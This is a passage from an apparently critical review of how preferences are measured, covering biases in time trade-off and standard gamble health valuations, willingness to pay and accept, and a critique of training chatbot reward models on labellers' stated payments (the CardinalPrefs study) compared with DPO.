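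The biases in the gamble therefore mostly add up, while those in the time trade-off partly cancel, so correcting only one of the time trade-off's biases can make its results less accurate. Suppose the true value of an illness is 0.70, the low weight people give to distant years lowers the recorded value by 0.05, and the other two biases raise it by 0.05. The recorded value is correct, and a researcher who corrects only for the distant years will raise it to 0.75. However, the theory does not imply that the opposing biases are equal, and Bleichrodt warns that they may work differently in individuals than on average.

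### Ratings as a benchmark

Testing whether the biases cancel requires something to compare the time trade-off with. Doctor and colleagues used ratings pooled from 27 studies, because the errors caused by context should largely average out over many studies. In each study, the same people had valued the same described health states by rating and by at least one of the other methods.

Doctor and colleagues expressed each result as an effect size, the average difference between two methods divided by the standard deviation of individuals' differences. The effect size for ratings against time trade-offs was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.09) in 19 studies with 2,206 people. Ratings were clearly lower than gambles, with an effect size of −0.23 (−0.28 to −0.19) in 16 studies with 1,318 people. Correcting the gambles for probability weighting reduced this difference to −0.09. The full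 correction from prospect theory, which also allows for loss aversion, brought it to 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05). Doctor and colleagues conclude that the biases in the time trade-off largely cancel out, and that the formulas for correcting gambles work.

Both conclusions depend on the ratings being right on average. Combining studies removes errors only if ratings are as likely to be too high as too low, and researchers do not choose health states at random. If most studies include more mild states than severe ones, a state of middling severity will usually look worse than it should. Some people also avoid the ends of the line, which would lower the ratings of mild states across studies. Doctor and colleagues concede that ratings may have a systematic bias that nobody has identified. If so, the time trade-off and the corrected gamble have matched a biased benchmark.

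Another problem is that Doctor and colleagues corrected each study's average, because they did not have individual answers. Suppose two respondents give 0.50 and 0.90 in a gamble. The full correction turns these into 0.29 and 0.65, which average 0.47. Correcting their average of 0.70 instead gives 0.42. Doctor and colleagues reply that the two results converge as standard errors approach zero, and that most of the standard errors were small. But the discrepancy comes from differences between respondents, and a large sample has a small standard error even when its respondents differ widely.

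### Averages that match and people who do not

Two methods can give very different values for the same person even when the effect size is near zero. To calculate their effect sizes, Doctor and colleagues needed the correlation between people's answers to different methods, which they took from two studies. In Krabbe and colleagues' study, ratings correlated at 0.22 with gambles and 0.23 with time trade-offs. In a study of heartburn patients in Germany and Sweden, the figures were 0.16 and 0.25.

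Suppose people's ratings of a state and their time trade-off values both have a standard deviation of 0.20, and their correlation is 0.24, the figure used in the meta-analysis. The difference between a person's two values then has a standard deviation of about 0.25. An effect size of 0.04 is an average difference of only 0.01, but about a third of respondents would give two values more than 0.25 apart.

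Doctor and colleagues call these correlations "within-respondent", but Krabbe and colleagues calculated theirs across students, one state at a time. The correlations show that students who rated a state higher than their classmates did were only slightly more likely to give it a higher value in a time trade-off, which doesn't mean that a single student's answers about different states were unrelated. After Krabbe and colleagues standardised each method's scores, the state of health accounted for 72% of the variation in individual answers. The methods therefore agree fairly well that a severe illness is worse than a mild one, but poorly on whether one person minds a given illness more than another does.

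The gamble and the time trade-off correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.69. This may be partly because the students did both in one session, ten days after the ratings.

Balázs and Brodszky (2026), in *Do we agree on health state outcomes*, reviewed 12 studies that reported limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of the differences between two measurements. Across eight comparisons with gambles or ratings, time trade-off values differed by an average of −0.01. Among 194 Thai women with cervical cancer, time trade-offs and ratings had almost identical averages, 0.80 and 0.81, but the limits of agreement ran from −0.52 to 0.51. A woman whose time trade-off value was 0.80 could easily have rated her health at 0.40. The closest match was between time trade-offs and gambles in a Korean study, with limits of −0.14 and 0.07. That study used 46 described health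 states, while in most of the others patients valued their own health.

### Correcting gambles and time trade-offs

Any correction for loss aversion needs a reference point. *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004) tested the illness, full health and death as reference points. Its 45 respondents, two of whom were later excluded, valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis by both standard gamble and time trade-off.

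The gambles came closest to the time trade-offs when death was the reference point, which makes every outcome a gain. But van Osch and colleagues consider this implausible, since healthy people are unlikely to treat immediate death as their normal situation. They prefer to use the illness as the reference point, which gave values below the time trade-offs, and infer that the time trade-offs were also too high. In support, they note that correcting the time trade-offs for the lower weight of distant years barely changed them, so there was little downward bias to offset the upward ones. Doctor and colleagues used the same version of the gamble correction but reached the opposite view, because in their data it made gambles match ratings, which already matched time trade-offs. If each method may be biased, we can't tell which is right from whether they agree.

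Both teams took the strength of the biases from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money. In *QALYs without bias*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) instead used a long series of gambles over years of life to measure loss aversion, probability weighting and the value of extra years for each of 97 students. For a state with slight problems in walking and daily activities, the average was 0.75 in the standard gamble and 0.67 in the time trade-off. Correction lowered these to 0.51 and 0.49, and the differences for the other two states were also no longer significant. However, gaps of about 0.10 remained when the researchers fitted the usual formulas to each student's answers.

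The corrected values agree with each other, but they are hard to believe. They imply that a year with slight problems is worth about half a year in full health, whereas the Dutch value set puts it at 0.88 of a year. The students' uncorrected answers were already well below 0.88, so the sample and the wording of the questions probably explain part of the difference, but the correction made it larger.

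The students also differed greatly from one another. The median λ, the weight of losses relative to gains, was 2, but 12 of the 97 students gave gains more weight than losses. For gains, 41 students distorted probabilities in the opposite direction to the usual one. Correcting every student's answers with average figures would have moved some answers the wrong way.

### Asking respondents which value fits

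Another way to test a value is to show it to the person who gave it. In *What is it going to be, TTO or SG* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2020), 119 students valued five health states by time trade-off and standard gamble, saw their results on an interactive graph and judged which represented their view better. Overall they favoured the time trade-off, especially for severe states. When they could adjust the values, they lowered them on average. The adjustments support the view that gamble values are too high and suggest that time trade-off values may be too. The adjusted values are not an independent standard, though, because placing a state on a graph between dead and full health is much like rating it.

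Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, combined such a check with individual corrections, this time for 150 members of the Dutch public. Their correction for loss aversion is easy to follow if every year counts equally. Suppose a respondent accepts seven healthy years in place of ten with an illness worth H. She gains 1 − H in each of the seven years and loses three years worth H each. If losses weigh λ times as much as gains, then

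7 × (1 − H) = λ × 3 × H

so H = 7 / (7 + 3λ). Without loss aversion this is the usual 0.70. The middle half of the respondents had a λ between 1.29 and 3.42, which gives values from 0.64 down to 0.41 for the same answer. They also differed about time: 37% gave more weight to near years, as economists usually assume, but 49% gave more weight to distant ones.

When respondents saw their values, they left between 38% and 69% of them unchanged, depending on the health state. They lowered values more often than they raised them, as the correction predicted, but by less than it predicted. A state with moderate problems in self-care, daily activities and mood averaged 0.80 in the original answers and 0.76 after respondents' changes. The formula gave 0.70 or 0.67, depending on the reference point. The researchers suggest that the formula may overcorrect. Respondents may also have stayed too close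 to the numbers on the screen, as people do with a first offer in a time trade-off.

For states worse than being dead, the choice of reference point mattered far more. The worst state averaged −0.68 before correction. Correction lowered this to −0.94 with one assumed reference point and −3.41 with the other, and raised the standard deviation from 0.42 to 1.28 and 7.79 respectively.

### What a correction can do

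For a population average, a correction can remove much of the known difference between standard gamble and time trade-off values. The evidence is fairly consistent that the correction should lower gamble values, since time trade-offs, prospect theory and respondents' own adjustments all suggest they are too high. How much to lower them is uncertain, and interviewing more people would not settle it, because a larger sample reduces random error but does not correct a wrong reference point.

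A single respondent's answer is much harder to correct, and a model would learn from such answers if researchers used them as training labels. A correction that fits the average respondent may not fit her, and measuring her own biases takes many more questions, so errors in those answers carry over into the corrected value. Applying the same formula to all her answers will not change the order of her preferences, but it can change which differences are larger. Suppose she gives four states values of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70 in standard gambles. The first two differ by 0.04 and the last two by 0.10. After the full prospect-theory correction, the values are 0.91, 0.76, 0.51 and 0.42, so the first two differ by 0.15 and the last two by only 0.09.

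## Willingness to pay

A researcher could also ask the woman with arthritis how much money she would pay each month to be rid of the disease. Her willingness to pay is the largest such amount, at which she finds the cure and the money equally good. Her willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which she would give up something she already has, such as a treatment that keeps her well. As Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues (2020) explain in *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services*, economists use willingness to pay when people stand to gain something and willingness to accept when they stand to lose it.

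### How researchers obtain an amount

The simplest method is an open question about the most a person would pay. A payment card lists amounts for the respondent to choose from. Researchers also used to ask whether she would pay a given amount, then raise or lower it until her answer changed. This method fell out of favour because the starting amount affected the result, as it does in time trade-offs. In the yes/no format, each respondent sees one price and accepts or refuses it. Her answer shows only whether her limit is above or below that price, which is very little information about the size of her preference. Researchers therefore offer different prices to different people and estimate an average from the share who accept each one.

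The question format can greatly change the result. Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks what people would pay for something without a market price. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey that asked shoppers near Atlanta about paying for a programme to reduce the damage from oil spills. In the yes/no version, 34% of those offered the programme at $1,000 accepted. When other shoppers named their own amount, only 3% said $1,000 or more.

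If the product exists, researchers can use real money to reward honest answers. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, in which a buyer states the most she would pay and then draws a random price. She must buy at that price if it is no higher than her limit, and otherwise she cannot buy. Suppose a mug is worth £5 to her. If she says £7 and draws £6, she has to pay £1 more than the mug is worth to her. If she says £3 and draws £4, she misses a purchase that would have left her £1 better off. Saying £5 avoids both mistakes. A Vickrey auction works similarly, because the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Questions about health are usually hypothetical, because researchers cannot sell a cure that does not exist.

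### When money measures utility

Suppose a person's total utility is the utility of her money plus the utility of everything else. If she has an income of y and a cure would raise her utility by Δ, her willingness to pay P satisfies

u(y) − u(y − P) = Δ

where u is the utility of money. At this price, losing the money is exactly as bad for her as the cure is good. If u is linear over the range of payments in the question, every pound is worth the same amount of utility, m, and so

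P = Δ / m

She will then pay three times as much for a gain that is three times as large. A researcher can compare two of her gains without knowing m, because m cancels out.

Extra money usually matters less to people the more they have, so utility cannot be linear over every range. A common alternative is the natural logarithm, u(y) = ln y, which gives P = y × (1 − e^−Δ). The table shows what two people with different annual incomes would pay for the same gains in welfare.

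| Gain in welfare (Δ) | Payment with an income of £20,000 | Payment with an income of £200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | £20 | £200 |
| 0.05 | £975 | £9,754 |
| 0.5 | £7,869 | £78,694 |

Within each column, small payments are almost proportional to the welfare gain. A gain of 0.05 is 50 times a gain of 0.001, and the payment is 49 times as large. But a gain of 0.5 is ten times a gain of 0.05, and the payment is only eight times as large. The linear assumption is therefore reasonable for a few dollars spent on a better chatbot answer, but not for a cure that would cost a large part of someone's income.

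Within each row, the richer person pays ten times as much for the same gain because losing a pound lowers her utility by only a tenth as much. Willingness to pay therefore measures welfare in a unit that varies with income, even when people answer honestly.

### Income weights

In cost–benefit analysis, a change usually counts as beneficial if the people who gain would pay more in total than the losers would accept as compensation. *Differences between willingness to pay and willingness to accept for visits*, a study of family doctors, sets out this rule. Suppose an analyst uses total willingness to pay to choose between treating one person with £200,000 and nine people with £20,000 each, and the treatment would raise each person's welfare by 0.05. The rich person would pay £9,754, and the nine others would pay £8,779 between them. The analyst would treat the rich person, although treating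 the nine others would produce nine times as much welfare.

Income weights are meant to correct this. The analyst multiplies each payment by

(reference income / person's income)^η

where η is a number that describes how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. Logarithmic utility corresponds to η = 1. With a reference income of £20,000, the richer person's weight is then 1/10, and her £9,754 counts as £975, the same as the poorer person's payment.

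The result depends heavily on η. Her payment counts as £3,084 if η is 0.5 and as £308 if η is 1.5. Her choices between gambles might show how quickly money loses value for her, but not whether a pound matters as much to her as to someone else with the same income. Anyone using the weights has to assume that it does, even if one of the two has three children and large medical bills, so the weights cannot provide evidence for this comparison between people. They are also exact only for small payments, because the value of a pound changes as a person gives up more of her income.

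### Paying the same amount for more

A measure of magnitude should give larger numbers for larger benefits. Desvousges and colleagues tested this by asking 1,205 shoppers how much they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in which migrating birds were dying. Some read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

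Additional birds may matter less to people, so they need not value 200,000 birds a hundred times as much as 2,000, but it would be strange if the other 198,000 were worth almost nothing to them. The answers varied widely, so the true average for the largest number of birds could plausibly be up to about $37 higher than for the smallest. Even that would be an increase of less than 50% for a hundred times as many birds. Shoppers may have named a sum they thought suitable for a good cause, with little attention to how much good it would do.

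Exxon paid for the study after its tanker the *Exxon Valdez* spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. The company stood to gain if such surveys proved unreliable, but Desvousges and colleagues say it did not influence their work.

In their linear model, income had no significant effect on payments for the birds, which is another problem for income weights. If rich and poor shoppers both say $25 because it seems a suitable donation, a weight of 1/10 on the rich shoppers' answers will make their concern for birds look ten times smaller for no good reason.

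Payments for health depend more on the size of the benefit, but still less than they should. Krabbe and colleagues told their students to imagine having 700 guilders a month after rent, food and other fixed costs. The students said how much of it they would permanently give up to recover from each state of health. The table compares their average payments with the health lost in each state, as measured by their time trade-offs on a scale from the worst to the best imaginable health.

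| State of health | Health lost | Payment per month (guilders) | Payment per 0.01 of health lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some problems with daily activities | 0.074 | 92 | 12.5 |
| Some problems with self-care, daily activities and mood | 0.214 | 169 | 7.9 |
| Severe pain, and some problems with walking, daily activities and mood | 0.410 | 279 | 6.8 |
| Severe pain, severe problems with walking, self-care and daily activities, and some with mood | 0.722 | 381 | 5.3 |

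The loss of health in the last state is nearly ten times as large as in the first, but the payment is only about four times as large. This may be partly because each guilder matters more to the students as they have fewer left. If utility is logarithmic in the 700 guilders, the average payments imply that the last state is about 5.5 times as bad as the first, still well below ten. The payments were also less reliable than the other answers, and students often contradicted themselves.

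The price of a QALY calculated from such payments would depend on which illness people were asked about. Payments for the mildest state in the table imply that a year in the best rather than the worst imaginable health is worth about 15,000 guilders, while payments for the most severe state imply about 6,300.

Questions about small risks can have the same problem. Suppose people would pay £40 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, and £50 to reduce it by 2 in 10,000. If each person would lose 20 QALYs by dying, the first reduction gains them 0.002 QALYs on average and the second 0.004. The implied value of a QALY is then £20,000 for the first and £12,500 for the second. Diminishing value does not explain this difference well, because under expected utility twice the reduction in risk is worth twice as much, and these payments are small enough for utility to be nearly linear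 in money.

### The gap between paying and accepting

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave half of a class of 44 students a mug that cost $6 in the university shop. They held a market in which owners could sell their mugs to the other students for real money. The median owner wanted at least $5.25, while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75, depending on the round. If ownership had not affected the mugs' value, about 11 should have changed hands in each round, but only one to four did. The same students traded almost as predicted when the goods were tokens they could exchange for a known amount of cash, so neither confusion nor a habit of haggling explains the gap.

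The gap is larger for some goods than for others. According to Rotteveel and colleagues, a review by Tunçel and Hammitt found that people wanted 3.28 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, and 6.23 times as much for environmental goods. Rotteveel and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.86 for health care from six studies, excluding anyone who answered zero. *A systematic review of the willingness-to-accept and willingness-to-pay disparities* (Wang, Yan and Li, 2025) found a median ratio of 1.61 across 35 health studies or subgroups, with a range of 0.14 to 29.19. The highest ratio came from a study in Nigeria in which only about five of 104 patients (4.8%) gave a valid answer to the question about accepting money.

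Standard theory predicts some gap, because paying makes a person poorer and accepting payment makes her richer. With logarithmic utility, the ratio is e^Δ. For the gain of 0.05 in the example above, the ratio is only 1.05. For it to reach 1.86, she would have to be willing to pay 46% of her income. The theory allows a larger gap if money cannot replace what she would lose, as may be true of her health, but money can normally replace a mug.

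Kahneman and colleagues attribute the gap to loss aversion. If the mug has a utility of U, losses count λ times as much as gains, and utility is linear in money, an owner will ask for an amount proportional to λU. A buyer, who experiences the payment as a loss, will offer an amount proportional to U/λ. The ratio of the asking price to the offer is then λ², so a λ of about 1.4 would make the asking price about twice the offer.

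This explanation implies that people who are more loss-averse in gambles should have larger gaps. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) found little sign of this in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, which reports surveys of 4,000 American adults who bought and sold lottery tickets with real money at stake. They also found that the amount a person would pay for a ticket barely predicted the amount she would accept for it. Switching from one question to the other would therefore change which people seemed to value the ticket most, as well as the average value. Health services may be different. In *Gaining or losing*, people asked for 66% more on average to give up a primary care service than they would pay for it, but over half gave the same amount for both.

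### Stated amounts and real payments

People often say they would pay more than they actually pay when the money is real. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared stated and real payments in 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.35, but a few very large ratios raised the mean to 2.60. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people overstated what they would pay for consumer goods by an average of 21% in 77 studies. Kanya et al. (2019) think researchers have not taken into account other ways in which hypothetical surveys may differ from real sales.

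People overstate larger amounts by proportionally more, which distorts the ratios between amounts. If everyone overstated every amount by 35%, the ratios would still be correct. By one of Murphy and colleagues' estimates, a stated $10 corresponds to a real payment of about $10, but a stated $32.50 corresponds to only about $16. A good with the higher stated amount would then seem more than three times as valuable as one with the lower amount, although people would pay only about 1.6 times as much for it. This estimate compares different goods and studies, so it may not describe how one person's answers change. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more overstatement for expensive products, perhaps because people who do not have to pay can ignore their budgets.

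### Can better surveys solve these problems?

Practitioners of contingent valuation reply that careful surveys can be accurate, and that no other method can measure how much people value a wild place they will never visit. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson cites more than 30 tests that compared separate groups of people to see whether willingness to pay changes with quantity, in response to the criticism that few such independent tests exist.

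Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, defends respondents in a foreword to its 2010 edition. He argues that people shown only one quantity have a harder task than shoppers, who can compare alternatives. Many researchers now use choice experiments, in which people see several options with different benefits and prices. Boyle cites evidence that, compared with contingent valuation, answers in these experiments vary more with quantity, but people may overstate what they would pay by more.

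Researchers also try to reduce overstatement directly by reminding respondents of their budgets, warning them that people tend to exaggerate, or asking how certain they are. Murphy and colleagues found that such techniques reduced overstatement in one version of their analysis, but the effect was no longer significant when they replaced a variable for student samples with one for group settings. Choice-based formats, such as yes/no questions and payment cards, were more consistently associated with less overstatement. For consumer goods, though, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that inferring willingness to pay from choices among products produced about 10 percentage points more overstatement than asking for it directly.

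Critics also question what counts as passing a test of quantity. In 1993 a panel appointed by the US government said it would consider a survey unreliable if the answers responded inadequately to the size of the environmental damage. In 2012 Desvousges and two other economists proposed criteria for adequacy, which Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) dispute in *On the adequacy of scope test results*. With enough respondents, a rise from $80 to $85 for a hundred times as many birds would be statistically significant, but it would be poor evidence that the payments measure how much people care about the birds. Economic theory doesn't determine how large the rise should be, because it is consistent with people caring less about each additional bird. But it predicts that payments for small reductions in the risk of death will be nearly proportional to the reduction, so questions about those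 reductions provide a stricter test.

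## Willingness to pay for better chatbot answers: a direct test

After proving that choices alone cannot identify the best model, Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure how strong people's preferences are. They hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers who had labelled chatbot answers before, and asked what a better answer was worth to them. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 of these judgements.

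### How the labellers put a price on an answer

The labeller put the answer she preferred on top and typed in the most she would pay to get it instead of the other one. The instructions said that at any higher price she should prefer to keep the money and accept the worse answer. Naming an amount took her 6–10% longer per item. In another version of the task, labellers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement with a value of 1. The dataset includes both kinds of valuation.

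People stated what they would pay, but nobody actually paid. Whitfill and Slocum cite Murphy and colleagues' review as evidence that stated and real payments are not very different. But if people exaggerate large amounts by a greater percentage than small ones, as one of that review's estimates implies, improvements with large stated amounts would get too much weight in training.

Labellers earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another. The bonus gave them a reason to guess what others would say instead of reporting their own preferences. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of shared items. Only one person labelled each pair in the training data, so nobody else's answer could offset a careless one.

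To check that the amounts were not just noise, Whitfill and Slocum compared training on the amounts with training on the choices alone. The mean squared error was 56% lower with the amounts, so they seem to follow some pattern that a model can learn. However, the comparison favours the model trained on amounts, because only it was trained to minimise squared error. The pattern could also reflect something other than importance, such as answer length.

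### Training on the size of a preference

Suppose a labeller would pay w to replace answer y₁ with answer y₂ to prompt x. A reward model r can learn from this by minimising

(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) − w)²

summed over all pairs. Whitfill and Slocum mostly used a cheaper version based on DPO, which treats the change in a chatbot's own probabilities as its reward. If π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) was that probability before training, the lead of y₂ over y₁ is

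h = β × [ln(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)) − ln(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x))]

where β controls how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Ordinary DPO gives each pair a penalty of −ln(1 / (1 + e^−h)). The cardinal version replaces this with (h − w)².

Before training, h is 0 for every pair. A small increase in h reduces the DPO penalty at the same rate for all pairs, but it reduces the cardinal penalty at a rate of 2w. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, where a medical correction is worth 100 and a bit of tidying 0.2, the correction gets 500 times as much initial influence. With the cardinal penalty, training also stops increasing h once it reaches w, whereas the DPO penalty keeps falling as h grows. But mistakes in the amounts matter more. A labeller who types 1,000 instead of 100 gives that pair ten times the influence it should have.

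### When payments identify the best model

Theorem 4.2 is the positive counterpart of the impossibility result. With enough payment data, a developer will always find the model she prefers if she fits a reward model by squared error and then chooses the available model with the highest total reward. The proof relies on the earlier conditions on her preferences and on her utility being linear in money. The set of available models must also be compact, which guarantees that one of them has the highest total.

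Under these conditions, the value of a model π is

Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x) × r(x, y)

and the payment for replacing y₁ with y₂ equals r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁). With enough payments, the squared-error fit recovers these differences for every prompt. It cannot recover the constant that might be added to all the rewards for one prompt, but this doesn't matter, because every model has to answer every prompt and so gets the same constant. Money gives the developer a common unit for comparing a gain on one prompt with a loss on another, which her choices between answers did not provide.

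The proof treats the stated payments as exact. If labellers made random errors that averaged zero, a large enough dataset would cancel them out, since minimizing squared error fits the average. More data would not correct for a tendency to exaggerate large amounts.

The formula for a model's value also has no separate term for how often people ask each prompt, so r has to include this. A labeller who thinks about a single conversation might offer to pay $50 for better advice on a rare poison and $1 for a better email. If users ask for help with emails a thousand times as often, the email improvement is worth more in total. Her payments would then lead to the right model only if the developer accounted for how often each prompt occurs, for example by sampling prompts from real use.

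### Predicting a choice between two models

People would need a long time to decide which of two full chatbots they prefer, so Whitfill and Slocum first used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers compared the two answers to each prompt, said how much they would pay for the better one, and said which model they preferred overall. Both training methods started from an equal mixture of the two models and could produce any other mixture. A method succeeded if it gave the larger share to the model the labeller preferred overall.

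If each model has one fixed answer to each prompt, DPO favours the model that wins more of the three prompts, and the cardinal method favours the one with the larger total payment. They can disagree when one model wins two prompts by a little and the other wins the third by a lot. The experiment therefore tests whether adding up payments predicts an overall preference better than counting wins does.

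The cardinal method chose the preferred model more often than DPO did, in 90.27% of 401 cases compared with 83.29%. The whole gap comes from the 48 cases in which the methods disagreed, where the cardinal method succeeded 44 times and DPO 16 times. These successes add up to more than 48 because a case counted as a success for both methods if the labeller was indifferent between the models. The totals imply that there were 12 such ties, 32 cases in which only the cardinal method was right, and 4 in which only DPO was.

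This is the study's best evidence that the payments contain useful information, because people judged the models directly. But the labellers who named the payments also chose between the models, and they may have tried to be consistent with their earlier answers. Whitfill and Slocum report that they piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results. If the 401 cases include the pilot, the reported gap is probably an overestimate. The published standard errors match those for 401 independent cases, but the same labellers judged many of the cases.

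The test also does not require much precision. If one model wins two of three prompts, the payments only have to show whether the third prompt matters more than the other two together. Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" might often be enough.

### Training with perfect labels

The next experiment used a normal training run but simulated the labeller. Whitfill and Slocum fine-tuned a reward model on CardinalPrefs and treated its scores as the true values of answers. For pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, the cardinal method was given the exact difference between the scores, while DPO was given only which score was higher. They used both methods to train a version of Mistral-7B, a small language model with 7 billion parameters.

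The cardinal method improved average reward over the starting model by about 50% more than DPO did. After 2,000 training steps, it was already ahead of where DPO was after more than 14,000. On a validation set of 1,000 pairs, the two methods did about equally well where the scores were close, but the cardinal method did better where the difference was large, as expected if it gives up small gains to obtain large ones.

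Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. They tested this with simulated labels that had no errors, so the conclusion doesn't follow for real ones. The simulated labeller never misread an answer or named a round number, and the reward model that supplied the labels also scored the result. The experiment shows how much a developer could gain from knowing how strong people's preferences are, but it didn't test whether people can report that.

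The set-up may also have made DPO look worse than it would with human choices. The simulated labeller always chose the answer with the higher score, even when the difference was tiny. If people choose less consistently when two answers are close in value, their choices contain some information about how much better one answer is, which DPO could have used.

### Training with real payments

Finally, Whitfill and Slocum repeated the training with the labellers' own answers from CardinalPrefs and tested the models on pairs they had held back, scoring the results in several ways. In the payment-weighted score, a pair with a $10 payment counts ten times as much as one with a $1 payment. For the importance-weighted score, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how much the difference in quality mattered, from 1 to 10. It also classified each improvement as substance or style.

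| Measure | DPO | Cardinal method |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred answer, where the improvement was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred answer, where the improvement was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

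The results match the theory's prediction. The methods do almost equally well when every pair counts the same, and the cardinal method does better on pairs that matter more and worse on style. But a coin toss would pick the preferred answer 50% of the time, so neither model learned much about these labellers' preferences. Both models did worse than a coin toss even on the pairs that Claude considered important and on improvements of substance.

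The cardinal method's largest advantage on the held-out pairs is in the payment-weighted score. The method was also trained on payments, so a higher score shows that the model learned something about which pairs get large payments, but not that those pairs deserve more weight. If labellers had paid more for long answers, for example, a model that learned this habit would have scored well too. On Claude's ratings, which are a more independent check, the advantage was three percentage points. On Arena-Hard, which is also independent of the labellers, the cardinal model won about 55% more often, but this is only roughly two extra wins per hundred comparisons.

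Whitfill and Slocum gave no standard errors for these results, so it is hard to say which differences could be due to chance. The figures for style equal 6/9 and 5/9, so there may have been very few stylistic pairs. The results also changed a great deal with β, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, the cardinal method picked the preferred answer 65.0% of the time and DPO 50.0%, while at 0.25 both did so only 34.0% of the time. The cardinal method was ahead on the payment-weighted and importance-weighted scores at all three settings, which is some reassurance about the direction of the effect, but its size remains very uncertain.

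The methods differed by less than half a percentage point on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. This is unsurprising, because the payments were meant to change the model's priorities, not to teach it facts.

### The payments or the new penalty?

The cardinal method uses the payments, which DPO does not, and it replaces DPO's penalty with a squared error. Either change could have improved the results.

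Identity preference optimisation (IPO), an existing method, makes only the second change. As *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains, IPO uses a squared error but sets the same target for every pair (h = ½ in the notation above). Compared with DPO, this strengthens training on pairs with a small true difference and weakens it on pairs with a large one. If the cardinal method beat IPO on the same data, the advantage would have to come from the payments.

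Another control is to shuffle the magnitudes among the pairs while leaving the choices alone. Kaufmann and colleagues tested their method this way on human comparisons of chatbot answers, replacing the strength of each preference with a random value. Their reward model still predicted held-out choices better than a Bradley–Terry model trained for the same number of passes through the data. On a different benchmark, however, only informative strengths helped. A new training method can therefore appear to benefit from magnitudes that contain no information, at least on data like its training data.

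Later work on AI-generated ratings gives the idea of using magnitudes some support. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, trained three language models, including the same fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, on choices together with the gap between two answers' ratings. Their two best methods beat DPO and IPO in average win rates. They also beat a method that, like Whitfill and Slocum's, fits only the gaps by squared error. One of the two adds the penalties together:

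−ln(1 / (1 + e^−h)) + (g − h)² / (2V)

where g is the rating gap and V is the variance of its errors. If the ratings are unreliable, V is large and the choices have more influence. This might suit stated payments, since a labeller may know which answer she prefers but have little idea what the difference is worth. Viano and colleagues prove that the benefit depends on how accurate the ratings are, and they expected theirs to be accurate because a strong language model had produced them. Their results do not show that people's payments would be accurate enough.

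### One developer and five labellers

Theorem 4.2 and the impossibility result both concern a single developer. The labellers stand in for her, and the theory doesn't cover what to do if they disagree about how much an improvement matters.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. If one labeller's amounts have a standard deviation of $10 and another's have a standard deviation of $1, $20 from the first counts as much as $2 from the second. This is sensible if the first labeller is richer or uses bigger numbers, but it removes a real difference if she cares more about good answers. Nobody can tell from the amounts alone which explanation is true, so the weight each person gets depends on the rule.

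This may be good enough for a company that wants consistent instructions from its staff. It is a weaker basis for estimating users' welfare, because five paid labellers are not a sample of users. The labellers also valued answers to prompts they had been given, and those answers may have had no consequences for their own lives.

### An experiment that would settle more

A stronger test would train several models on the same pairs, with the same choices, and vary only the magnitudes and the penalty.

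| Magnitude attached to each choice | Penalty | What it would mean if real payments did better |
|---|---|---|
| None | DPO | Payments or the squared error help |
| The same for every pair | Squared error | The variation in payments helps |
| Real payments, shuffled among each labeller's pairs | Squared error | It matters which pair each payment belongs to |
| "Slightly better" or "much better", converted to numbers | Squared error | Naming an amount adds something to a simpler label |

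The researchers would tune β separately for each method and repeat every training run to tell real differences from luck. People who had not supplied labels would then use the trained models for their own tasks, without knowing which was which, and choose the one they wanted to keep.

Real money would be easier to use at this stage, because a researcher can sell access to a model. Someone who has read two answers already has the better one, so there is nothing left to sell her. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), participants could bid up to $15 from a bonus for premium access to the model they preferred, with a randomly drawn price, but the paper treats the bids as hypothetical or only weakly tied to real incentives. Participants in PRISM-X, who came from 52 countries, stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, but Kirk and colleagues did not sell any subscriptions.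 A study that made enforceable sales to that broader group of users could test whether training on stated payments produces a model that people will pay more to use.

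## Preference-strength labels in reward-model datasets

A labeller may be sure that one answer is much better than another, rather than slightly better, even if she has no idea whether the difference is worth $2 or $20 to her. Preference-strength labels require only the first judgement, and several public datasets already contain them.

### The grades and what they mean

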